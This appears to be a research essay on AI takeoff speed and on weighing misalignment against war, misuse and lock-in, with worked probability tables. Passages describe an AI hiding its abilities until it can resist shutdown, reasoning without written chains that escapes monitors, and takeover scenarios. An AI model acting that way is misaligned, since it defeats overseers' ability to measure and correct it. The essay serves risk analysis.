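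No company has a large lead on the index either. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. Astra set a record in mathematics but was three points behind Fable in software engineering.

Naam mainly objects that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do at work. On research tasks that employees actually gave to AI, he calculates an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on the index are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts had implied.

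Other tests of real work gave similar results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models kept improving exponentially on tasks where a computer can check the answer. But when METR asked the models to design new AI tests, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

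AI agents are getting better at messy work too, though from a lower level. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*, estimates that its agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved, so these figures could overstate or understate the gain.

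### How the forecasters did

Hanson has so far been right that no single AI project would get far ahead of the rest. Several companies are close in capability, and others copy them within months. He was much less accurate about the technology. He expected brain emulations to arrive first, but machine learning has advanced far faster than brain uploading, as Astral Codex Ten pointed out.

Yudkowsky's forecast is harder to score, because he thought everything could grow at a steady rate until a sudden catastrophe. The years before the catastrophe would then look much the same as on Christiano's view. The two men took months to find a question they could bet on, and settled on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky thought this a little more likely than Christiano did. Astral Codex Ten gave the deadline as the start of 2025, and systems from OpenAI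 and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Whatever the exact terms, the result slightly favors Yudkowsky, who expected it sooner.

They also disagreed about using AI to improve AI. Christiano argued that AI would be mediocre at this before it was great at it. Yudkowsky replied that "before" might mean a month, or even an hour. According to Astral Codex Ten in 2022, OpenAI's programming tool Codex was probably already making AI research a little easier. Four years later AI helps a great deal but still can't do the research alone, so the mediocre stage has lasted years, as Christiano expected.

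Christiano turned this kind of evidence into numbers in 2023. If takeoff is slow, he argued, general AI systems should be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. If it is fast, the explosion could come at almost any level of revenue. He spread the fast view's probability evenly over the six factors of ten between $10 million and $10 trillion. He guessed that revenue in 2023 would be about $1 billion, so AI had already passed two of the six without an explosion. The fast view gave that a chance of 2/3 and the slow view made it nearly certain, so the odds should shift towards a slow takeoff by

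1 ÷ (2/3) = 3/2

At $100 billion, AI would have passed four of the six, and the total shift would be a factor of 3.

AI revenue has since passed that mark. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. In August 2026 Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion, and The Business Times put OpenAI's above $40 billion. On Christiano's reasoning, someone who initially gave a fast takeoff a 40% probability should now give it about 18%.

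A critic answered that belief in a fast takeoff implies nothing about the revenue of today's systems, just as the law of conservation of energy can't be used to predict how quickly tritium decays. He thought language models might level off, perhaps after becoming as important as the internet, before someone found a different method that led to general intelligence. Christiano replied that if ordinary AI transforms the world first, the takeoff is slow by definition, so anyone who predicts a fast takeoff must expect that ordinary AI won't do so.

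I think Christiano is right that the fast view rules some things out, but how much the odds shift depends on how he spread the probability. If a believer in fast takeoff puts 80% of the probability on revenues above $100 billion, reaching that level shifts the odds against fast takeoff by a factor of at most 1.25. As Christiano admitted, revenue growth before an explosion can only count against a fast takeoff or leave the odds unchanged.

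A gradual start also does not guarantee a slow finish. By November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano expected very rapid progress soon, thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months, and wanted developers to pause. World output has not yet doubled in any four-year period, so if it began doubling every year soon after such a burst of AI progress, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test, despite the years of smooth progress before it.

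### How much AI now speeds up AI research

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that the share of its research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The company also reported that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

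Takeoff speed depends on whether AI is improving faster as a result. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version of the same report and called a higher true figure plausible.

METR then spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the main findings:

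- Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.
- AI assistance probably accounts for most of the present acceleration, though other causes mattered more in late 2025.
- METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

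This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, but there are good reasons for caution. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Naam suggests that Anthropic gained much of its speed by catching up with the leaders. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

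Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details could show other developers how to go faster.

The industry as a whole has sped up less. OpenAI's 16.4 points a year is only about 17% above Epoch's 14. Mowshowitz replies that a doubling shows up only if one counts unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026.

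METR's finding shows that AI can speed up research substantially, but one year of data is not enough to tell whether the speedup will keep growing. Even a doubled pace is not yet the self-sustaining growth that Yudkowsky compared to a chain reaction.

Forecasters have still reacted strongly. Mowshowitz reports that Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for an AI that surpasses humans at AI research from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance of this happening in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He also thinks people should not have needed METR to tell them what the companies had been saying for months.

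### Why a smooth past may not settle the future

Steady AI progress can produce a sudden change in what AI can do in the world. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a hypothetical AI whose IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a third-tier journal. The year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society, though it improved at the same rate in both years.

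Yudkowsky's favourite example of a sudden jump in ability is evolution. The number of neurons grew about fourfold from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but the first step changed little while the second led to nuclear weapons. If 500 million years of evolution are scaled to the length of AI research since 1955, the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans correspond to about one year. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a few simple changes could bring large gains. AI companies are already trying hard to make their systems useful, which should leave fewer easy gains to find all at once.

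OpenAI's data on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, partly support both sides. They measure perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts better. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that perplexity barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. Overall ability still rose steadily during that period because developers had found other ways to improve the models, chiefly by training them to reason. So a smooth overall trend can depend on a new method arriving when an old one stalls, and the next may arrive late or add more than the last. Yudkowsky commented on the graph that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Toby Ord, who has written widely on AI trends, suspected that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of how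 OpenAI measured it.

Models' ability to reason without writing anything down did improve well ahead of its trend. This matters for safety because developers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. Researchers using data up to April 2026 forecast that models would pass a seven-minute horizon without written reasoning by 2028 and reach thirty minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, although the tests were nearly too easy to measure it. Astra leads the Epoch index by only two points, so someone watching only the overall score would have missed this jump.

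Systems might also hide what they can do. Yudkowsky argued that an AI that expected people to shut it down could pretend to be weaker until it was strong enough to win. Published scores would then rise slowly while the danger rose fast. So the smooth record is good evidence against large jumps in the abilities people can measure, but weaker evidence about abilities that nobody tests or that a system has reason to hide.

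### Where attention went

Astral Codex Ten argued in 2022 that the slower a takeoff people expect, the less they should try to get every technical detail right in advance, and the more they should help governments and companies steer a stream of new technologies. If people followed this advice as gradual progress became more plausible, we would expect attention to have moved away from the risk of a single misaligned system.

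Attention shifted to some extent. The 2008 debate and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* centred on one system pulling ahead. By 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe were arguing that structural risk mattered, Christiano was describing slow ways to lose control, and Bostrom was writing about individuals who might use a new technology to destroy civilisation.

AI companies later published their own safety policies. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three companies test each model for particular dangerous abilities and promise stronger safeguards if it crosses a threshold. The main thresholds concern help with biological and other weapons, hacking, and the ability to act or do AI research without people. The weapons and hacking thresholds mostly address misuse,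 while the third addresses loss of control, which remained one concern among several.

A threshold is useful only if models approach it slowly enough for a company to notice and respond. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind explicitly assume that AI will improve roughly continuously as computing power and research effort grow, without large sudden jumps, so that developers can find and fix problems as they appear. They also accept that AI might speed up its own development. The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment and leaves structural risks to others.

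*Gradual Disempowerment* appeared in January 2025, followed by *AI-Enabled Coups* and *AI 2027* in April. Organisations that test models were already paying more attention to loss of control again. In its November 2025 progress report, METR (2025) wrote that evaluating GPT-5 before release had inspired it to assess the risk of catastrophic loss of control across the industry. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report arguing that automated AI research posed little risk. It found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, partly because it overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

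The subject reached a much wider audience after the July break-in and Amodei's September call for a slowdown. In late November, the American business programme Marketplace explained recursive self-improvement in *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026).

### What moved it

Belief in gradual progress can't fully explain the shift in attention. In 2025, new work on disempowerment was mainly about slow change across many institutions, but work on coups also grew, and it was mainly about a few people controlling the best AI. If people had only been adjusting to a slower takeoff, only the work on disempowerment should have grown. Both risks depend on AI that can replace workers, officials and soldiers, which had become much easier to imagine by then.

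The dates help to separate the effect of arguments from the effect of products. The 2019 papers came three years before ChatGPT, so specialists did not need a popular chatbot to widen their list of dangers. The company frameworks all came after ChatGPT, when OpenAI and its competitors had millions of users and governments were asking what a criminal could do with their models. Politics probably also favoured biology and hacking, because governments already have agencies responsible for weapons and computer crime but none responsible for misaligned AI. But ChatGPT was also the kind of useful, imperfect forerunner that Christiano had predicted. Gradual progress may therefore have changed company priorities through the products it made possible, so it is impossible to say exactly how much each cause contributed.

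The evidence that incidents affected attention to risk is better for 2026. OpenAI reports that documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and that growth sped up significantly after its response to the break-in. Some of the increase came from new hires and some from researchers who changed subject. This is one company's account of itself, and the rise began before July, but it is more direct evidence than a count of papers because it measures what people spent their time on.

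Lifland and his fellow forecasters said METR's November report, not the break-in, influenced their new dates the most. The break-in was evidence about how likely misalignment is at a given level of ability, while the report was about how soon more capable systems might arrive. The report renewed concern about loss of control even though AI was still improving without a visible jump and no company had a large lead.

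## How takeoff forecasts turn into a ranking of risk sources

To judge whether misalignment, war or misuse is the largest risk, we need a takeoff forecast, such as AI overtaking human researchers in 2027, guesses about how dangerous each kind of takeoff would be, and a way to combine the two.

### The calculation

The method has four steps:

1. List the possible takeoffs and give each a probability, so that the probabilities add up to 100%.
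2. Estimate the absolute risk from each source within each takeoff.
3. For each source, multiply its risk in each takeoff by that takeoff's probability and add up the results. This gives the source's overall absolute risk.
4. Divide that by the total for all sources to get the source's share.

If takeoff 1 has probability *p*₁ and a source carries risk *r*₁ in it, and so on for the others, the source's overall risk is

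*R* = *p*₁ × *r*₁ + *p*₂ × *r*₂ + …

Suppose the only possibilities are the fast world and slow world A from the earlier table of invented figures. The risk from misalignment is 30% in the fast world and 10% in the slow one, and the risk from everything else is 5% and 15%. If the fast world has a 30% chance, misalignment's overall risk is 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 10% = 16%, and the risk from everything else is 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 15% = 12%. Misalignment's share of the total is 16 ÷ 28, or 57%.

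| Chance of the fast world | Misalignment | Everything else | Misalignment's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 14% | 46% |
| 30% | 16% | 12% | 57% |
| 60% | 22% | 9% | 71% |

The ranking flips when the probability of the fast world crosses one in six. Misalignment leads by 25 points in the fast world and trails by 5 in the slow one, so its lead and deficit cancel out when the slow world is five times as likely.

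This threshold comes from comparing misalignment with all other sources combined. If the 15% in the slow world consisted of 5% each from misuse, war and human seizure of power, misalignment would be the largest single source in both worlds, regardless of the takeoff forecast.

The threshold also assumes that every slow takeoff resembles world A. In slow world B, where developers race throughout, misalignment carries a 30% risk and everything else 20%. If more than a third of slow takeoffs are like world B, misalignment is the largest risk even if a fast takeoff is impossible. The ranking can therefore depend more on why a takeoff would be slow than on how likely it is to be slow.

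### Why averaging the shares gives the wrong answer

With a 30% chance of the fast world and a 70% chance of slow world A, misalignment's share of the overall risk is 57%. This share has to be calculated from the absolute risks in each world. Averaging misalignment's shares in the two worlds, 86% and 40%, gives 54%, which is too low.

The average is too low because catastrophes are more common in the fast world, where the total risk is 35% instead of 25%. The fast world has 30% of the probability but accounts for 37.5% of the catastrophes, so misalignment's share in each world should be weighted by the fraction of catastrophes that happen there. The error is small here, but it can reverse the ranking. With a 20% chance of the fast world, misalignment's correct share is 52%, but averaging the shares gives 49%.

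The error from averaging shares is much larger when one world is far more dangerous than another. Suppose you give a 10% chance to MIRI's view, on which misalignment carries a 90% risk and everything else 1%. You give the other 90% to an optimistic view, on which misalignment carries a 1% risk and everything else 9%. Misalignment's share of the risk is 99% on the first view and 10% on the second, so the average share, weighted by your confidence in each view, is 19%. But the absolute risks come to 9.9% for misalignment and 8.2% for everything else, so misalignment's correct share is 55%, and it ranks first even though you are fairly sure that the pessimistic view is wrong.

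### How likely a fast takeoff is

In 2023, Davidson estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by their value, to being able to do all of them. Assuming AI would reach that end point by 2100, he gave a 10% chance that this would take less than three months, 25% for less than a year, 50% for less than three years and 80% for less than ten.

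His reasoning used effective compute, which combines the computing power used for training with improvements in algorithms. His best guess was that the end point needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the starting point. He thought effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold a year during the takeoff, and could grow a hundredfold a year. The takeoff lasts nearly six years at fivefold growth and two years at hundredfold growth.

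Davidson also gave figures for takeoff measured from when AI can do 20% of AI research to when it can do all of it. On this measure, the chance of a takeoff in less than a year falls from 25% to 10%, because he expected AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy, so the measured period starts earlier. In the calculation, misalignment's share is 55% with the 25% figure and 46% with the 10% figure. The ranking can apparently change with the definition of takeoff, even if the forecaster's beliefs stay the same.

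The mistake is to change the definition of a fast takeoff without changing the risk estimates. A takeoff that lasts less than a year from the earlier starting point is rarer and more extreme, so its misalignment risk should probably be above 30%. The slow group would also include some fairly quick takeoffs, which should raise its misalignment risk too.

Davidson's distribution is now mainly of historical interest. He assumed AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need an enormous amount of training, and thought such AI was unlikely by 2030. When he assumed it needed a hundred-thousandth as much training, his estimated chance of a takeoff in less than a year rose to 40%. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes that computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected. By his own argument, that should make a fast takeoff more likely than he thought.

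In Forethought's 2025 paper *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden asked the narrower question of how much progress would come from better software alone if AI had fully automated AI research. They gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress, at recent rates, would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

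These forecasts are about amounts of progress, so we can turn them into chances of a fast takeoff only if we know how far AI has to go to reach superintelligence. By these forecasts, the chance is 60% if superintelligence is three years of ordinary progress beyond automated research, and 20% if it is ten years beyond.

The AI Futures Project measures takeoff from an automated coder, which could replace all of a leading company's programmers, to superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its model runs many simulations of AI research with different guesses about the inputs. In December 2025, using Lifland's guesses, the model gave a 26% chance of takeoff in less than a year and a 43% chance of takeoff in less than three years. Lifland himself estimated 30%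 and 60%, mostly because the model leaves out AI speeding up chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo also expected somewhat faster takeoffs than the model did, but he trusted it less on takeoff speed than on dates.

The table puts each estimate into the calculation with the same invented risks as before.

| Forecast | What counts as fast | Chance | Misalignment's share |
|---|---|---|---|
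| Davidson, 2023 | From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in under a year | 25% | 55% |
| Davidson, 2023 | From 20% to 100% of AI research in under a year | 10% | 46% |
| Forethought, 2025 | Over three years of progress in under a year | 60% | 71% |
| Forethought, 2025 | Over ten years of progress in under a year | 20% | 52% |
| AI Futures Project's model, 2025 | Automated coder to superintelligence in under a year | 26% | 55% |
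| Lifland, 2025 | The same | 30% | 57% |

Most of these figures are close enough to the one-in-six threshold that a modest change in the risks would reverse the ranking.

Later updates lengthened some of the forecast takeoffs and shortened others. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed the model to reflect that developers have to train a new AI system before they can benefit from better training methods, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead also made the takeoff last at least six months in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for unforeseen delays. But he capped the length of many of the other takeoffs, because AI would probably speed up chip production.

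A one-year cutoff is crude. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence in a single year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the story's pace, which would stretch the takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later revised the pace to about 75%. At either pace, the same events take longer than a year, so the takeoff moves into the slow column. Misalignment risk surely doesn't drop from 30% to 10% as soon as a takeoff lasts longer than a year. A careful forecaster would use more than two groups, or let the risk change smoothly with the length of the takeoff.

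### What happens if governments step in

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as technically feasible. Anyone who expects governments or companies to slow it down has to account for that separately.

Suppose that, without a slowdown, there is a 30% chance of the fast world and a 70% chance of a world like B. Misalignment risk is then 30% and its share is 66%. If there is a 25% chance that governments agree to slow down, which produces world A instead, the probabilities become 22.5% for the fast world, 52.5% for world B and 25% for world A. Misalignment risk drops to 25%, but its share only falls to 62%.

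The risk from everything else barely changes in this example, from 15.5% to about 15.4%, because slowing down lowers it in world B and raises it in the fast world. So someone who looked only at the shares would see a slowdown as a minor change, although it removes a sixth of the misalignment risk.

### How dangerous each takeoff would be

Most published risk estimates do not depend on takeoff speed. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent questions to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020 and received 75 replies. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and say how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause.

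On average, they gave 49% to three takeover scenarios. One was a single hostile system that quickly becomes able to dominate the world (16%). The others were Christiano's two stories, about systems that seek influence (16%) and systems that pursue measurable goals (18%). They gave 26% to war and misuse combined, and 25% to "other". The three takeover figures add up to 50% rather than 49% because of rounding.

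These are shares, so the respondents had already done the last step of the calculation themselves. A respondent who thought an AI catastrophe had a 1% chance could give the same answers as one who thought it had a 90% chance. Nobody can convert the 49% into an absolute risk, or tell how that share should change if a fast takeoff becomes more likely.

Only the first scenario specifies a fast takeoff. Of the respondents, 69% said they had lowered their probability for that scenario since entering the field. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett caution that these respondents may have done so because they decided another catastrophe would probably happen first, not because they doubted a fast takeoff.

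The averages also hide a lot of disagreement. A quarter of respondents gave the first scenario 5% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Respondents rated their confidence in their answers from 0 (random answers) to 6 (complete certainty), and the median was 2.

In 2023, Christiano published an estimate of a 22% chance of an AI takeover. He gave another 9% chance that most humans die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism, within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He gave a further 15% chance that the future is permanently ruined in some other way in that period, such as by a lasting dystopia. The total risk is 46%, and takeover makes up 48% of that total.

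That is very close to the survey's 49%, but Christiano warned that his numbers had about half a significant figure and that he might say 33% one day and 66% another. He did not say how the risks differ between a fast takeoff and a slow one, but he did think the chance of a takeover might be about 50% without any policy effort to prevent it and 22% with realistic efforts.

Christiano's latest estimate, in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), is closer to what the calculation needs. He puts the chance of a takeover at roughly a coin flip if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high with realistic policies. The coin-flip figure covers one source of risk in one kind of future, where developers both hurry and take few precautions, so it doesn't show how much of the danger comes from the hurry.

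Kokotajlo gives an even broader figure, about a 70% chance of catastrophes such as human extinction on the present course, according to *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü. A single total like this can't be used to rank sources of risk.

### Four political futures

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from MIRI's technical governance team, gives the most complete set of conditional ratings. It rates four risks under each of four possible responses to advanced AI. One of these risks is "lock-in", in which the world becomes stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

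| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries build the means to halt dangerous AI, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| The US government races to build superintelligence in a national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private companies compete with little regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Countries keep AI slow by threatening to sabotage one another | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

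Barnett and Scher sort their futures by politics rather than takeoff speed, but the second and third rows are a rough test of the usual claim about polarity. Misuse risk is low with one national project and high with many companies, as the claim implies. Lock-in is worse with one project, which supports the argument about human seizure of power. But war is more likely with the national project, because other countries would see it as an American attempt to dominate them. The risk of losing control is high in both rows. Barnett and Scher consider it the default outcome of building superintelligence soon, so dividing the work among several companies doesn't help much.

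They give no probabilities for the futures and no numbers for the ratings, so anyone who wants a ranking has to supply both. Suppose low means 1%, mid means 5% and high means 20%, and the four futures, in table order, have chances of 10%, 30%, 40% and 20%. Loss of control then comes first at 15.1%, followed by war at 12.1%, lock-in at 9.5% and misuse at 8.6%.

If we swap the chances of the last two futures, giving mutual sabotage 40% and lightly regulated competition 20%, war comes first at 15.1% and loss of control falls to 12.1%. But "high" may not mean the same thing in every column. If it means 50% for loss of control and still 20% for war, loss of control leads again, at 27.1%. Barnett and Scher's general pessimism about alignment suggests they might prefer the 50% figure, but the table alone doesn't show this.

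None of the estimates discussed here completes the whole calculation.

| Estimate | Form | Sources of risk | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021 | Shares | Takeover, war, misuse, other | An AI catastrophe having happened |
| Christiano, 2023 | Absolute risks | Takeover, other deaths, other lasting harm | Realistic efforts at prevention |
| Christiano, 2026 | Absolute risk | Takeover only | Building AI as fast and easily as possible |
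| Greenblatt's plans, 2025 | Absolute risks | Takeover only | Political support, which also changes the time available |
| Barnett and Scher, 2025 | Low, mid or high | Loss of control, misuse, war, lock-in | Government policy |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | Absolute risk | All together | The present course |

Combining Lifland's probability of a fast takeoff with Christiano's 50% estimate requires assuming that Christiano's scenario of rushed development is the same as Lifland's fast takeoff. That assumption is probably wrong, because developers could build AI as quickly as possible and still need four years if the research is hard.

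### How severe each catastrophe would be

The calculation so far treats all catastrophes as equally bad. To account for severity, one can multiply each source's absolute risk by the average harm its catastrophes would cause before adding and dividing.

With a 10% chance of the fast world, the risk from misalignment was 12% and the risk from everything else was 14%. Misalignment would still do more expected harm if the other catastrophes were, on average, less than 86% as bad. That seems quite likely if many of them are wars or attacks that leave most people alive. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an online post, argues that AI-related catastrophes are far harder to recover from than other global catastrophes. If so, the comparison depends heavily on whether a nuclear war that AI helped to start is as hard to recover from as an AI takeover or only as hard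 as an ordinary nuclear war.

Weighing risks by severity can also lower misalignment's rank. Davidson argues that a human dictator might be worse than an AI one, which would give seizures of power more weight. Christiano thought that people might survive an AI takeover. In his 2023 estimates, takeover accounts for 11 of the 20 percentage points of risk, or 55%, if we count only cases where most humans die within ten years, but 48% if we count all permanent harm.

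### Where gradual loss of control goes

Counting gradual loss of control as structural risk instead of misalignment also raises the one-in-six threshold. Suppose that 4 of the 10 percentage points for misalignment in slow world A come from gradual loss of control. Counting them as structural risk would lower misalignment to 6% in that world and raise everything else to 19%. Misalignment would then lead only if the chance of the fast world were above about 34%, instead of 17%. Lifland's 30% is well above the old threshold but below the new one.

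The survey shows the same effect. Christiano's story about measurable goals received 18%. If we count it as structural risk, the takeover scenarios fall from 49% to about 32%, while war, misuse and structural risk together rise from 26% to about 44%. The "other" answers add uncertainty, because some respondents used them for variations on the takeover scenarios. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett also acknowledge that the scenarios could overlap.

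### When the inputs move together

A forecaster who changes one estimate often has reason to change others. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. The calculation doesn't use that date, but it does use the chance of a fast takeoff, which the date may affect.

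In the AI Futures Project's December model, earlier arrival tends to come with faster takeoff. One measure of takeoff speed is how strongly better AI researchers speed up the next improvement. In 17% of all simulations, this feedback was at least as strong as in the model behind *AI 2027*, where each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. Among simulations in which AI surpassed human programmers in 2027, 35% had feedback that strong. If we use these percentages as rough estimates of the chance of the fast world, misalignment's share rises from 50% to 60%. So a forecaster who moves the date to 2027 without also raising the chance of a fast takeoff would underestimate misalignment's share.

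Kokotajlo doubted this connection. If AI takes longer to arrive, companies will have built far more computing power by then, and AI that suddenly learned to do research could use all of it. On that view, a later date might mean a faster takeoff, with misalignment making up a larger share of the risk.

Misalignment can also make AI's effect on the world more sudden. In 2023 Davidson guessed that AI able to do all cognitive work might follow about three years after AI able to do a fifth of it. He thought aligned AI would take about ten years to spread through the economy, because regulators, workers and cautious managers would slow it down. Misaligned AI could ignore them. Its effect might be modest until the systems realised they could take control, and then become overwhelming almost at once.

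If we measure takeoff speed by AI's effect on the world, we will therefore find that misalignment is common in fast takeoffs, partly because misalignment made them fast. Slowing the spread of AI through the economy would not necessarily reduce misalignment risk by as much as this correlation suggests. To estimate that reduction, we need to measure how quickly AI's abilities improve before any human or AI tries to take over.
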